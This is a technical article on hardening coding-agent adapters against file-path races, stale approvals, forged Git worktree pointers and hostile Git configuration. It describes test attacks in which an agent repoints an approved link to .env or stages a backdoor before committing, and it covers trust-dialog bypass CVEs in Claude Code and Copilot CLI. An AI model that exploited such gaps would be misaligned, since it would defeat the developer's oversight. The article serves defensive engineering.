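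A command can also leave a hard link for a later command to use. Before running each command, Commey's prototype scans the workspace and blocks the command if any regular file has more than one name. The scan is necessary because the sandbox matches resolved paths and cannot detect hard links. It takes longer as the workspace grows, and it blocks commands in ordinary repositories cloned from a local path. The kernel has to enforce the restriction on everything else a command opens.

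## How can an adapter use exactly the file it checked?

A real-path check returns a path that was correct when the check ran. To open the file, the adapter passes that path to the kernel as text, and the kernel looks up every component again. If a directory on the path has changed since the check, the adapter opens a file it didn't check. This check-to-use race is known as TOCTOU (time of check to time of use).

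Suppose the agent asks to read docs/rates.md in "orders" while a program from an earlier command is still running in the workspace:

| Moment | Adapter | Leftover program | Where docs/rates.md leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Resolves the path and accepts it | | /work/orders/docs/rates.md |
| 2 | | Replaces "docs" with a link into the billing project | /work/billing/docs/rates.md |
| 3 | Opens the path it accepted | | /work/billing/docs/rates.md |

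The check gave the right answer at moment 1. Repeating it just before opening the file would shorten the gap but not close it. *Traversal-resistant file APIs* (Neil, 2025) describes the same sequence in Go, where code that resolves the links, checks the result and then opens it is still vulnerable to the race.

The problem is much older than coding agents. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, take their definition from a 1996 paper by Matt Bishop and Michael Dilger on race conditions in file accesses. Commey also cites that paper, along with 2010 work by Suresh Chari, Shai Halevi and Wietse Venema on gaining privileges through path names. In the classic case, an ordinary user swaps a file or link after a more privileged program checks it but before the program uses it.

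That attacker needs access to the same file system, and Neil points out that few machines now have several users. But a coding agent creates the same risk on a single-user machine. As Commey observes, the agent can request a command that leaves a process running, and that process can change the workspace during a later request. The process needs no special permission to rename a directory there, and it can try repeatedly. A developer can also make the same swap by accident when switching branches, if "docs" is a directory on one branch and a symbolic link on the other.

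### Opening the file from a fixed starting point

When a program opens a file or directory, the kernel returns a handle, called a file descriptor on Unix-like systems. The descriptor still refers to the same object even if another program renames it or gives its old name to something else. An adapter can therefore open the workspace root once, keep the descriptor for the whole session, and open every file relative to it.

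The system call openat opens a name relative to a directory descriptor. The adapter runs the real-path check as before, takes the part of the result below the root, and opens one component at a time:

```
open_checked(root_fd, relative):
    names = components(relative)
    if names is empty:   return root_fd
    dir = root_fd
    for name in names, except the last:
        dir = openat(dir, name, O_DIRECTORY and O_NOFOLLOW)
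        if that failed:   refuse
    return openat(dir, last of names, O_NOFOLLOW)
```

O_NOFOLLOW makes the call fail if the name refers to a symbolic link. In the example, the walk reaches "docs", finds a link and stops. Repositories with legitimate internal links still work, because the check has already resolved those links. Any link the walk meets must have appeared after the check.

Opening the whole path in one call with O_NOFOLLOW is not enough. According to the Linux manual's *openat2(2)*, that flag affects only the final component, so the kernel would still follow a link in place of "docs". Commey made this mistake in the first version of his prototype's read operation.

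Walking the resolved path also avoids a race that Neil describes, in which someone moves a directory while the kernel is partway through a path containing "..". The resolved path has no "..", so the walk never goes up to a parent directory.

The walk keeps the adapter below the root, but the adapter can still open the wrong file there. Another program might rename .env to docs/rates.md after the check, without using a link. Before reading, the adapter should therefore compare the device and inode numbers it recorded during the check with those of the file it has just opened. It has to get the second pair from the descriptor, because using the path would start another lookup. Matching numbers show that the file is the same one, though a program may have edited its contents in place.

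Commey's prototype writes through a temporary file, which also helps against races. The prototype creates the file in the directory that the walk reached and moves it over the target with renameat. If someone has put a link at the target's name, the rename replaces the link and leaves the linked file untouched. Opening the target directly could empty the wrong file before the adapter detected the problem. The temporary file has its own permissions, so the adapter has to copy the target's permissions to it, or an edited script may no longer be executable.

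### Ready-made versions

Since version 5.6, Linux can do the whole walk inside the kernel with the call openat2, which takes a directory descriptor, a path and a set of restrictions on the lookup. With the restriction RESOLVE_BENEATH, the open fails if any part of the lookup leaves that directory. It also fails on every absolute link, even one that leads back into the workspace. This isn't a problem for an adapter that passes in a resolved path, because the links in it have already been followed. The adapter can also add RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS to refuse any link that has appeared since the check.

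The error codes EXDEV and EAGAIN need different handling. EXDEV means the kernel detected an escape, or a mount-point crossing if the adapter prohibited those. EAGAIN can mean the kernel could not rule out an escape through "..", perhaps because of a concurrent change. The Linux manual permits a retry in that case. If a few retries fail, the adapter should refuse to open the file. It should never fall back on an ordinary open, even if the kernel is too old to have openat2.

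RESOLVE_BENEATH currently also blocks magic links, special entries under /proc that can lead directly to an object outside a container. The Linux manual says this may change, so it recommends requesting RESOLVE_NO_MAGICLINKS explicitly. Another option, RESOLVE_IN_ROOT, treats the workspace as the top of the file system, so an absolute path resolves to a location inside it. This option has the same drawback as rewriting paths.

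Aleksa Sarai's kernel patch for this feature lists archive extractors as an obvious use and traces the idea to Capsicum, a FreeBSD security project. FreeBSD's first version had a bug that made it effectively insecure, and FreeBSD 13 replaced it with one modelled on Linux's. Even operating-system developers have got this wrong, so an adapter's developer has good reason to use existing code rather than write a path walk by hand.

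Go programs can use os.Root, added in Go 1.24, to open a root directory and then call methods that accept only names below it. On Unix-like systems, os.Root uses the openat family of calls. It follows relative links that stay inside the root and rejects absolute ones. On Windows, its open handle prevents anyone from renaming or deleting the root directory. Neil warns that paths with many components can be much slower to open this way.

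According to its documentation, Go's os.Root doesn't prevent a program from crossing mount points or opening device files or special files under /proc. Neil explains that the design defends only against things an ordinary user can create, such as links. An adapter that uses os.Root still needs to check the list of mounts.

Researchers have found two flaws in os.Root itself. In CVE-2026-27139, directory listings looked up each entry's details by path, so a directory swap could reveal whether a file outside the root existed and how large it was, but not its contents. The developers corrected this in Go's *os* package. In the more serious flaw, according to Go's *Vulnerability Report* (2026), os.Root on Unix followed a link out of the root if the link was the last component and the path ended in a slash. Go versions 1.25.12, 1.26.5 and the second release candidate of 1.27 fix it. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-39822*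 traces the flaw to openat, where O_NOFOLLOW does not stop the kernel from following a link written with a trailing slash. The walk above avoids this because splitting the path into components removes the slash.

Rust has a similar library, cap-std, whose Dir type represents an open directory. According to docs.rs' *cap-std 4.0.3*, it refuses any ".." or link that would lead outside that directory, and its file functions support Linux, macOS, FreeBSD and Windows. A companion library on docs.rs adds a function that writes a file atomically through a temporary file. RustSec reports that, until version 3.4.1, a flaw in cap-std allowed certain spellings of Windows device names to give access to devices such as printers and modems.

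These libraries restrict only the code that uses them. In *Introducing cap-std, a capability-based version of the Rust standard library*, sunfishcode presents this as an advantage because a program can adopt the library without sandboxing its whole process. According to the library's early documentation on docs.rs, cap-std is not a sandbox for untrusted Rust code, which could call the ordinary file functions instead. An adapter can therefore use cap-std for its own file tools, but not to confine commands.

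Neil notes that the Node.js file-system interface lacks the openat calls, so os.Root remains vulnerable to races when a Go program runs on Node.js. An adapter written for Node.js can pass its file operations to a small helper written in Go or Rust. Otherwise, it must ensure that nothing else changes the workspace while it works.

### A broker that decides on objects

Commey's prototype both walks the path and removes the programs that could interfere. He calls the design Zero-Trust Agent Cells in an October 2026 preprint. A cell is a kernel sandbox around the agent's process. Inside it, the agent can load its runtime, but it cannot read the workspace, start programs or open network connections. To do any of these, it must send a signed request to the broker, a separate program outside the cell.

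The broker verifies the signature and resolves the request to an object, such as a file identified by its path and inode, or a program with its full list of arguments. It applies the policy to that object and waits for a reviewer if the policy requires one. It then carries out the operation, checking that it has reached the object it authorised. For a file read, it walks the path component by component and compares the file's inode with the authorised one. The broker writes a log entry before and after the operation.

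The second defence against races is that a program the broker starts cannot start another, so it leaves nothing running when it ends. The broker also handles requests one at a time. Together, these rules mean that no program from an earlier request is running while the broker checks and opens a file.

Commey tested the directory swap ten times in each of four configurations. It succeeded every time with both the walk and the process ban removed, and never with either or both in place. The first result is more informative because it shows that an attacker doesn't need luck to win this race. The failures are weaker evidence, since a swap that worked a quarter of the time would still fail all ten trials about one time in 18. The case for the defences rests mainly on how they work, and the trials covered only directory swaps.

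Another program could still replace the target during a write, because the broker uses one system call to compare the target's directory entry with the one it authorised and another to rename the new file over it. The process ban and the one-at-a-time rule exclude programs that the agent started, but not the developer's editor. If the developer saves the same file between the two calls, the rename could overwrite their changes. A swapped link couldn't redirect the write elsewhere, because the walk has already fixed the directory. Programs and working directories have less protection, because the broker identifies them by path and keeps no descriptor for them.

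An adapter for ordinary projects may not be able to use the process ban, since build tools and test runners often start helper processes. The alternative is to make sure every descendant process has ended before the adapter handles the next request. Commey notes that stopping the command's process group doesn't guarantee this, because a child can leave the group. On Linux, a control group (cgroup) tracks all the descendants, so the adapter can stop them together.

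### Approval is also a check

A user's approval of a request is a check, and minutes may pass before the adapter acts on it. During that time, the agent can change what the request refers to.

Commey found two flaws of this kind in his own system. Originally, an approval covered only the parameters of a request. After a reviewer allowed the agent to read a test certificate through a link, the agent pointed the link at .env, and the approval still matched because the request's text hadn't changed. In the other case, the reviewer approved a commit that corrected a typo, but the agent staged a file containing a backdoor before using the approval, and the commit included both changes.

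The corrected broker ties each approval to the cell, the tool, the exact parameters and the resolved object. If a file doesn't exist yet, the broker records that it is absent. For a Git operation, it records HEAD (which identifies the current commit), the current branch, the packed references (a file where Git stores branch and tag names) and the index (the content staged for the next commit). When the agent presents the approval, the broker resolves the request again and refuses if anything in this record has changed. In tests with the object and repository state removed from the record, the same two kinds of attack succeeded again.

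A change to HEAD matters even if the staged content is the same, because the index describes a complete snapshot, and committing it on top of a newer commit could undo the work in between. The broker also refuses forms of the commit command that collect unstaged edits, since these would add content the reviewer never saw.

An approval expires after ten minutes and works only once. If it could be reused, an agent could repeat an approved web request, and perhaps publish a release twice, because every recorded detail would still match. The broker stores approvals where the agent cannot write. It also locks the store during updates, because a reviewer's tool working from an old copy could otherwise restore an approval the agent had already used.

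The record leaves out working-tree files and some branch references. After a reviewer approves a merge from another branch, that branch may therefore gain a commit before the merge runs. Commey doesn't claim the same guarantee for merges, resets, checkouts or rebases. To provide it, an adapter would have to resolve the branch name to a commit identifier, show the reviewer that identifier, and merge that exact commit.

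*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) traces stale file checks and permissions that outlast their purpose to the same root cause, which is that a system authorises something once and trusts it forever. The paper also describes an old Claude Code flaw as this kind of race, because versions before 1.0.111 could run a project's code before the user had accepted the trust dialog. The comparison is loose, since the code ran before there was any approval to go out of date.

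### Races between tool calls

A race can also span several tool calls. The model reads a file in one call, spends a few seconds generating its next reply, and then requests an edit based on what it read. If the developer changes the file in between, both calls can still pass every path check.

Lilienthal and Hong studied this type of race with 66 tasks from AgentDojo, a test environment in which agents handle banking, travel, Slack messages and office work. They kept tasks with at least two tool calls and examined the correct sequence of calls for each. They labelled a task vulnerable if a later call relied on data an earlier call had read, and a change to that data in between could make the later call wrong. They found that 56 of the 66 tasks were vulnerable. This shows how often agents' plans depend on stable data, but it doesn't measure how often an attacker would succeed.

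They then tried three defences, using GPT-4o as the main model:

| Defence | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt rewriting | A model rewords the user's request to discourage plans with a gap | Vulnerable plans fell from 55 to 53 |
| State monitoring | A model labels risky pairs of tools, and a monitor halts a sequence that contains one | Detected 25 percent of vulnerable reference sequences and 14 percent of those the agent planned |
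| Tool fusing | The runtime combines a risky pair into one operation | In Slack tasks, the average gap fell from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds |

With all three in place, the share of executed sequences containing a vulnerability fell from 12 to 8 percent, or from about eight to about five in 66 tasks. The 12 percent is hard to reconcile with the 55 vulnerable plans that the researchers found by hand. A monitor that detects 14 percent of those plans would flag about eight, so the 12 percent may count only the cases that the monitor caught. If so, the real number of vulnerable sequences could be much higher.

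Tool fusing had the clearest effect, but it still leaves a gap of 0.07 seconds, and a program on the same machine can rename a directory in far less time. Fusing helps against accidental changes, but the adapter still needs to verify the object when it uses it to guard against a program that is waiting for the gap.

Rashidi's survey of 39 papers found only one other study of such races. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) examines races within a single step of a browser agent, in which the page changes after the agent has chosen where to click but before the click takes effect. According to Rashidi, the problem was common across ten open-source browser agents.

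Each time the agent reads a source file, the adapter records a hash of the contents. Before applying an edit, the adapter hashes the file again and refuses the edit if the hashes differ. The agent must then reread the file, so that it works from the developer's latest version and doesn't silently remove the developer's change.

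## How can an adapter tell that it is in the assigned repository?

Path checks keep an agent inside a directory, whatever that directory contains. By the time the agent starts in /work/orders, the developer may have switched branches, deleted the directory and cloned it again, or moved it aside and put another project in its place. The path checks would still pass in all three cases.

In Git identity binding, the adapter records which repository and revision the task concerns, and refuses to act when the workspace no longer matches. No single Git identifier is enough for this, so the adapter has to combine several.

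### Seven candidate identifiers

An adapter can look up the real path of the working tree, the Git directory and the common directory. The Git directory holds one working tree's HEAD and index. In an ordinary clone, the Git directory and the common directory are both the .git directory at the top of the working tree. The remote URL is the address a clone fetches new commits from.

The other candidates are the hashes of the root commit, the HEAD commit and the tree. The root commit has no parent and is normally the project's first commit. The tree hash covers the files in a commit but not its author, message or history.

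| Identifier | What it distinguishes | What it survives | What changes it | Who can forge it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real path of the working tree | Directories on one machine | New commits, rewritten history | A move; each clone has its own | Anyone who can rename directories there |
| Git directory | Clones, and the worktrees of one clone | New commits, rewritten history, a move of a linked worktree | A move of the main repository | Anyone who can write the worktree's .git file |
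| Common directory | Clones, but not the worktrees of one clone | The same as the Git directory | A move of the main repository | Anyone who can write the pointers to it, unless the adapter validates them |
| Remote URL | Projects, and usually forks | A move, a shallow clone, rewritten history | A clone from a local path, a new address for the project | Anyone who can edit the repository's configuration |
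| Root commit | Most unrelated histories | A move, a full clone, a fork | A shallow clone, a rewrite that reaches the first commit | Anyone who can copy the repository |
| HEAD commit | Revisions | A move, a clone, a fork, a shallow clone | Any new commit, a rewrite that reaches it | Anyone can copy it, but changing its content changes the hash |
| Tree hash | States of the tracked files | The same as HEAD, and a rewrite that leaves the files alone | Any change to a tracked file | Anyone who commits the same files |

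The remote URL doesn't reliably identify a repository. It is a line of text in the configuration, and the agent can change it with one command. It also varies between legitimate copies. The developer cloned /work/orders-copy from a local path, so its remote is /work/orders, and two clones of one hosted project may use an SSH address and an HTTPS address. *Deforking the World of Code* (Mockus, 2026) grouped 269 million public repositories into families by the commits they share and found that 5.5 percent of the families with more than one member were spread over several hosting services. A mismatched URL therefore doesn't prove that the project is different. The URL is still worth comparing before a push, because it determines where the work goes.

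A root commit can't be edited like this, but it identifies a family of repositories, and the adapter needs to identify one member. Research on forks has the opposite aim, which is to group related repositories. *Forking Without Clicking* (2020) proposed recognising forks by shared commits or source trees, since a hosting platform's own labels are specific to that platform. Mockus checked such a method against GitHub's labels and found that, in 46.1 million cases where the archive held both a fork and its parent, it put the two in the same group 99 percent of the time. Shared history is therefore almost no help to an adapter in telling which of the two it is in.

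Unrelated projects can also share commits. The largest set of repositories with an identical commit in Mockus's data had 267,200 members. He attributes such sets to trivial commits, such as empty first commits or standard licence files committed verbatim. A shallow clone causes the opposite error because it contains only recent history. Its oldest available commit appears to have no parent, so an adapter that looks for the root commit will find the wrong one.

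The HEAD commit's hash identifies the committed content of every tracked file and the history behind it, but not the repository's location. If /work/orders-copy is at the same commit as /work/orders, their HEAD hashes are the same. The files on disk may also differ from the commit, because the hash doesn't cover uncommitted changes.

Two repositories can share a tree hash without sharing a commit. *The Software Heritage Open Science Ecosystem* (2023) describes a classification by Zacchiroli that counts two repositories as related if a platform records the fork, if they share a commit, or if they had the same root directory at some point, which means an equal tree hash. Mockus mentions package mirrors that commit each release afresh, so the same source appears under entirely new commit hashes. If the developer corrects a typo in the last commit message, HEAD changes but the tree hash doesn't,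 so an adapter that compares tree hashes can report that the files are the same and ask whether to continue.

Identical clones have identical hashes, and a location can hold any content. A binding therefore needs at least one location and one commit.

### Asking Git for the locations

The command git rev-parse prints the top of the working tree, the Git directory and the common directory. The adapter should require the reported top to equal the assigned root. If /work/orders has lost its .git directory and /work is also a repository, Git searches upwards and reports /work. Without this check, the adapter would bind the session to all of /work.

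Environment variables can also change the output of rev-parse. According to Git's documentation, rev-parse prints GIT_DIR if it is set, and looks for a repository only if it isn't. A variable left over from another tool could therefore make the adapter record the billing project while running in /work/orders. LangChain's *Data locations* lists GIT_DIR and GIT_WORK_TREE among the variables that its coding agent, Deep Agents Code, does not accept from a project's settings file. An adapter should remove such variables from the environment before it runs Git. The command git rev-parse --local-env-vars prints all their names, so the adapter doesn't need its own list.

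Git may return the common directory as a relative path, which the adapter has to resolve before storing. A newer command, `git repo info`, can return canonical absolute paths, but Git's documentation for version 2.53.0 doesn't list that option, so adapters that support ordinary installations will need `rev-parse` for some time.

### The files behind a linked worktree

In /work/orders-fix, the linked worktree of "orders", the answer depends on several small files that refer to each other. Git (2025) describes them in its manual for the worktree command:

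| File or directory | Content | Role |
|---|---|---|
| /work/orders-fix/.git | gitdir: /work/orders/.git/worktrees/orders-fix | Pointer to the administration directory |
| /work/orders/.git/worktrees/orders-fix | The four files below, among others | Administration directory, private to this worktree |
| HEAD | A branch name or a commit | What this worktree has checked out |
| index | The staged content | What this worktree would commit next |
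| commondir | ../.. | Pointer to the common directory |
| gitdir | /work/orders-fix/.git | Back-pointer to the worktree |
| /work/orders/.git | Objects, branches, configuration | Common directory |

Git follows the pointer in /work/orders-fix/.git to the administration directory and uses that as the Git directory. The commondir file there points two levels up to the common directory. Git reads HEAD and the index from the Git directory, and commits and branches from the common directory. By default, all worktrees also share the configuration.

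Programs that read these files directly have to allow for variations. The administration directory usually has the worktree's name, but Git adds a number if another worktree has taken that name. Git can also write relative pointers, which a program must resolve from the directory of the file that contains them. A .git file doesn't prove that the directory is a linked worktree, because Git also uses .git files for submodules, which are separate repositories inside a project.

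### Forged pointers

Anyone who prepares a directory can write a .git file in it. Suppose a developer unpacks a stranger's project into /work/parcel, and its .git file points to the administration directory of orders-fix. A program that follows the pointers will identify /work/parcel as part of "orders". If the program stores permissions by repository, it will give the stranger's project the permissions of "orders".

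LangChain's *find_git_common_dir*, a function in Deep Agents Code, requires the pointers to agree in both directions. In outline, its documented rules amount to this:

```
common_directory(worktree):
    entry = worktree + "/.git"
    if entry is a directory, not a link:
        common = entry
    else if entry is a regular file:
        admin  = path given in entry
        common = path given in admin + "/commondir"
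        if the parent of admin is not common + "/worktrees":   refuse
        if the path given in admin + "/gitdir" is not entry:   refuse
        if admin has no valid HEAD:                            refuse
    else:   refuse
    if common lacks valid repository metadata:   refuse
    return real_path(common)
```

For /work/parcel, the function reaches the administration directory and reads the back-pointer, which names /work/orders-fix/.git. The function rejects /work/parcel because that isn't the file it started from. A forger could instead put a complete administration directory inside /work/parcel, with a matching back-pointer and a commondir file that leads to /work/orders/.git. The function rejects that too, because the directory isn't under /work/orders/.git/worktrees. To satisfy both rules, the forger would have to write inside the common directory of "orders", and someone who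 can do that doesn't need to pass /work/parcel off as part of "orders".

Claude Code normally asks whether the user trusts a folder before it runs the project's hooks, which are commands that the project's settings attach to session events. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-40068*, versions 2.1.63 to 2.1.83 read the commondir file to decide whether the user had already trusted the folder, but did not validate its contents. A malicious repository could name a trusted path there, and Claude Code would run the repository's hooks without asking. The user had to clone the repository and start Claude Code in it, and the attacker had to know or guess a trusted path.

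OSV's *GHSA-q5hj-mxqh-vv77* (2026) dates the advisory to 24 April 2026 and rates the severity 7.7 out of 10. Claude Code 2.1.84 fixes the flaw. MITRE's *Claude Code arbitrary code execution via git worktree commondir trust dialog bypass* (2026) records no exploitation in an assessment from 6 May. GitLab lists another Claude Code advisory, in which the agent could create worktrees named ".git" and move to worktrees outside the sandbox. An adapter that creates worktrees should therefore also validate their names and locations.

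Even a genuine worktree shouldn't automatically inherit trust. A developer may use /work/orders-fix to look at a stranger's proposed change, and that branch can contain hooks other than the ones they approved in /work/orders. The mutual check establishes which repository a worktree belongs to, but not whether it is the assigned worktree or whether its files can be trusted.

The check will sometimes reject a legitimate setup. If the developer moves `/work/orders-fix` with a file manager, the back-pointer still gives the old location. Running `git worktree repair` can correct it, but an adapter should not do this on its own. A Git commit message describes a case where someone copied a repository together with its linked worktree. The copied worktree still pointed to the original repository, and the repair command changed the original repository's back-pointer to the copied worktree. After such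 a repair, the mutual check would accept the copy as the original repository's worktree. The adapter should instead report the mismatch and let the developer decide which directory is correct.

### A binding record for "orders"

For the rounding error, the record might look like this, with an invented hash and invented numbers:

```
task               invoice-rounding
working tree       /work/orders        device 2049, inode 786434
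Git directory      /work/orders/.git
common directory   /work/orders/.git   device 2049, inode 786437
branch             refs/heads/invoice-rounding
assigned commit    9b1c7e04...         (full hash, SHA-1)
last known HEAD    9b1c7e04...
scope              src/, tests/
earlier changes    none
submodules         none
nested repos       none
remote             git@example.com:shop/orders.git   (compare before a push)
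```

The assigned commit has to come from the orchestrator or the user. If the adapter copied the commit it found at the start, it would accept a workspace that was already on the wrong branch and then enforce the wrong commit for the rest of the session.

The record includes the branch because two branches can be at the same commit. With only the hash, the adapter would accept a workspace on "main", and the agent's next commit would go there. The device and inode numbers help detect when the developer has deleted /work/orders and cloned it again. The path and perhaps the commit are unchanged, but the directory is new and any unpushed local branches are gone. A file system can reuse an inode number after a deletion, though not while the adapter holds the old directory open. After a restart, matching numbers are therefore good evidence that the directory is the same, but not proof.

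The adapter keeps this record and its record of the root outside the workspace. If the agent can write to the common directory, the adapter keeps them outside that directory too.

### When to compare it

At the start, the workspace must match every entry, with HEAD equal to the assigned commit. CleverThis publishes a controller for coding agents that makes a similar check. It gives each pull request (a proposed change awaiting review) its own directory. Before an attempt, it fetches from the remote and compares the latest commit on the pull request's branch with the commit named in the task. If they differ, it stops with a "stale input" error. Otherwise, it resets the working tree to that commit and deletes every untracked file, including ignored ones.

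Comparing commits is a sound way to catch an outdated task, but the controller doesn't check which repository it is in. If the directory already contains a .git entry, the controller skips the clone and uses what is there. It names the directory by joining the owner, repository and pull request number with hyphens, so pull request 7 of "tools-orders" from the owner "acme" gets the same directory as pull request 7 of "orders" from "acme-tools". The commit comparison would almost certainly stop the second task, since the two projects have different commits. But the error would probably indicate stale input, and the controller retries such tasks without counting the attempt, so it could repeat the same failure indefinitely. Comparing the remote URL as well would show immediately that the directory holds the wrong repository.

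The reset is reasonable in a directory that the controller created for one pull request, but in /work/orders it would destroy the developer's unfinished work. An adapter that shares a directory with a person should refuse on a mismatch and leave the files unchanged.

The adapter can avoid many mismatches by creating a linked worktree for each task, with HEAD at the assigned commit and no branch attached. The record then has "none" for the branch. Each worktree has its own HEAD, so the developer can switch branches in /work/orders without affecting the agent. But the new worktree won't contain files that Git ignores, such as a local configuration file, and the tests may need some of them.

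When a session resumes, the adapter compares the locations as before but checks HEAD against its last known value, because the agent may have committed since the session started. If HEAD has changed, the adapter can check whether the new commit descends from the old one on the same branch. If so, the developer probably added a commit, and the adapter can ask whether to continue from there. Otherwise someone has switched branches or rewritten history, and the adapter should stop.

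The branch and HEAD matter most before a commit, so the adapter compares both with the record, as it does when an approval is bound to the repository's state. After the commit, it stores the new HEAD. This comparison is more important with linked worktrees because they share branches. Git normally refuses to check out a branch that another worktree is using, but a user or program can override this. A commit in one worktree then moves the branch that the other has checked out.

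When the task ends, HEAD should equal the assigned commit or descend from it. `git merge-base --is-ancestor` tests this and exits with status 0 if it is true and 1 if it is false. Any other status is an error, which the adapter must not treat as a pass. A status of 1 usually means the agent amended or rebased the assigned commit, or moved the branch elsewhere. Some tasks require such changes, and their record must explicitly permit them.

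The adapter should then list the paths changed in every new commit and compare them with the scope. Comparing only the assigned commit with the final one would miss changes that were later undone. For example, if the agent commits a password and removes it in the next commit, the password remains in the history and goes out with the next push. The adapter should also turn off Git's rename detection, because otherwise a list of names shows a renamed file only under its new name. With detection on, if the agent moved billing.conf from the top of the repository into src, the list would contain only the new path, which is in scope.

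Merges need a separate rule. If the agent merges another branch, HEAD still descends from the assigned commit, but the result includes work that was not part of the task. An adapter can refuse merges unless the record names the commit to merge.

### What the commit does not cover

Developers often start an agent with unfinished edits in the working tree, and sometimes those edits are the reason for the task. HEAD is then correct but doesn't include the edits. The adapter can refuse to start, which is simple but inconvenient, or record a hash of every modified and untracked file. The hashes let it check on resume whether the files have changed, and at the end separate the agent's edits from the developer's. If both edited the same file, the adapter also needs a copy of the file from before the agent started. A fresh worktree would omit the developer's edits because it contains only committed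 files.

Git's ordinary list of changes omits ignored files, so the agent could rewrite .env or a build script in an ignored directory without affecting the final comparison. An adapter should include any ignored files that matter in its own list of hashes.

A submodule has its own commits, branches and HEAD. The containing project stores only the hash of the submodule commit it expects, so the HEAD of "orders" doesn't show which commit is checked out in the submodule. If the developer has checked out a different one, the tests run against that code. The adapter should either give each submodule its own record or exclude it from the scope. By its documented rules, LangChain's function would refuse to identify a submodule, because a submodule's Git directory normally lies under "modules" instead of "worktrees". An adapter that accepts submodules therefore needs a separate check. Git's *t1500-rev-parse*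 test covers a rev-parse option that prints the containing project's path when run inside a submodule and prints nothing elsewhere.

Submodules also complicate using one worktree per task. According to Git's manual, the worktree command can't move a linked worktree that contains submodules, and can remove one only with a force option. That option also removes worktrees with uncommitted changes, so the adapter has to check for those first.

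A nested repository is an independent clone inside the working tree that the outer project doesn't record as a submodule. If /work/orders/tools/rates is one, `git status` in "orders" lists it as a single untracked directory, or omits it if an ignore rule covers it, so edits inside it don't appear among the changed files. Git commands that the agent runs there apply to the inner repository, even though the path is inside the workspace. At the start of the session, the adapter should search for .git entries below the root, without following links, and either bind each repository it finds or put it out of scope. It should repeat the search at the end, because the agent may have created or cloned a repository during the session.

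A directory without Git has no commits to compare. Docs.rs' *agent_sdk/storage.rs*, from a library for building agents, identifies a project by Git's common directory, or by the working directory if it finds none. That rule is convenient for deciding where to store a session's files, but it would be dangerous as a safety check because deleting .git would turn a failed comparison into a successful one. The record should state whether the subject has a repository, and the adapter should refuse if a repository has disappeared.

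For a directory that never had a Git repository, the adapter can record the real path, the device and inode numbers, and a list of files with their hashes. It can then detect a replaced directory or a changed file, but it can't check whether the current contents descend from the original ones, and hashing a large directory takes a while. Keeping a private Git repository for the directory, stored outside the workspace, gives the adapter a commit to compare with and a way to restore files.

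None of these comparisons blocks a write. Suppose the agent fixes the rounding error in src/totals.py, then runs a test script that also overwrites a rate table in /work/billing. At the end, the workspace is the assigned one, HEAD descends from the assigned commit, and every changed path in "orders" is in scope, so the adapter accepts the result. Running the comparisons after every command would not catch the overwrite either, because the record describes only "orders".

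## Can an adapter trust what Git reports about a workspace?

An adapter compares a workspace with its binding record by getting the current commit and the changed files from Git. Git first reads the repository's configuration in /work/orders/.git/config, where some settings name programs for Git to start. Whoever wrote that file can therefore run code through the adapter's safety check. OSV's *GHSA-9ccr-r5hg-74gf* (2026), an advisory on GitHub's coding agent Copilot CLI, lists rev-parse, status and diff among the commands that can start such a program.

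core.fsmonitor, the setting that comes up most often in these advisories, is meant to make Git faster. According to Git's documentation, it lets git status get the list of changed files from a monitor instead of scanning the whole working tree. The setting can turn on Git's built-in monitor or give the path of another program, which Git then runs.

An adapter normally checks the workspace before it starts the agent, so the agent's sandbox may not exist yet. No approval dialog appears either, because the model hasn't requested anything. HOL's *CVE-2026-71963* describes this problem in Hermes, a coding agent that ran Git to collect information about the repository before the first prompt. The fix covered seven places where Hermes called Git automatically, including its workspace snapshot and worktree setup. An adapter should send all its Git calls through one function, so that one fix protects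 them all.

### Where the configuration comes from

Cloning doesn't copy the source repository's configuration or hooks, so cloning an untrusted repository and inspecting its history is generally safe, according to Git's manual. But running Git in a .git directory that itself came from an untrusted source is unsafe. Such a directory can arrive through a shared zip file, shared drive, synchronised folder or USB stick, according to Manifold Security, quoted in Expert Insights' *Hackers can get Claude Code, Cursor and other AI agents to hack*.

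If the agent can write to .git, it can change a clean clone's configuration before the adapter runs its final comparison. Docker's *Workspace trust* warns that files inside .git, such as hooks, don't appear in git diff output, so the developer may not notice the change.

Git can also find the wrong repository because it searches parent directories. GitHub's *Git security vulnerability announced* (2022) describes the resulting vulnerability, CVE-2022-24765. On a shared Windows machine, another user could create C:\.git\config, and every Git command run outside a repository would then read it. Git 2.35.2 stops the search when it reaches a directory with a different owner. To work in someone else's repository, a user has to list it under the safe.directory setting; otherwise Git won't parse its configuration.

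The first version of this check didn't verify who owned the Git directory or the .git pointer file. OSV's *CVE-2022-29187* lists Git 2.37.1 and updates to seven older release lines as the fix.

File ownership is a poor test of whether a coding agent can trust a workspace. A developer who unpacks a stranger's archive normally owns all the extracted files, including .git/config, so an ownership check passes.

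Git can also use a repository embedded in a project's files. A bare repository has no working tree and keeps its configuration, HEAD file and objects in one directory. Git does not track a directory named .git, but a bare repository can have any name, so a project can contain one as ordinary files and a clone will include it. If the agent runs Git inside that directory, Git applies the embedded configuration.

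Copilot CLI had this flaw, CVE-2026-45033, which OSV rates 8.5 out of 10. A pull request or a compromised dependency could have brought in the embedded repository. The first fixed version is 1.0.43, according to both OSV's version range and NVD's *CVE-2026-45033*, although one line of OSV's entry implies that 1.0.42 is safe.

The fix sets safe.bareRepository to "explicit", which makes Git reject a bare repository unless the command or the GIT_DIR variable names it. Git accepts this setting only from system or user configuration or the command line, since a hostile repository could otherwise turn it off. By default, Git still allows all bare repositories. In April 2026, Schindelin (*safe.bareRepository*) proposed making "explicit" the default in builds that include Git's planned breaking changes, and the default may change for everyone in Git 3.0.

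Setting safe.bareRepository to "explicit" doesn't protect against an ordinary .git directory with a hostile configuration. The company grith, which sells a security proxy for agents, tested a configuration with a malicious file-system monitor on Git 2.43.0. The monitor ran with Git's default settings and with safe.bareRepository set to "explicit", but not when core.fsmonitor was set to an empty value.

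### Settings that start programs

On 1 September 2026, Francisco Rosales of Manifold Security published eight findings of this type in seven coding agents. According to grith, the affected agents included Claude Code, Codex, Qwen Code, Goose, Grok Build and Hermes.

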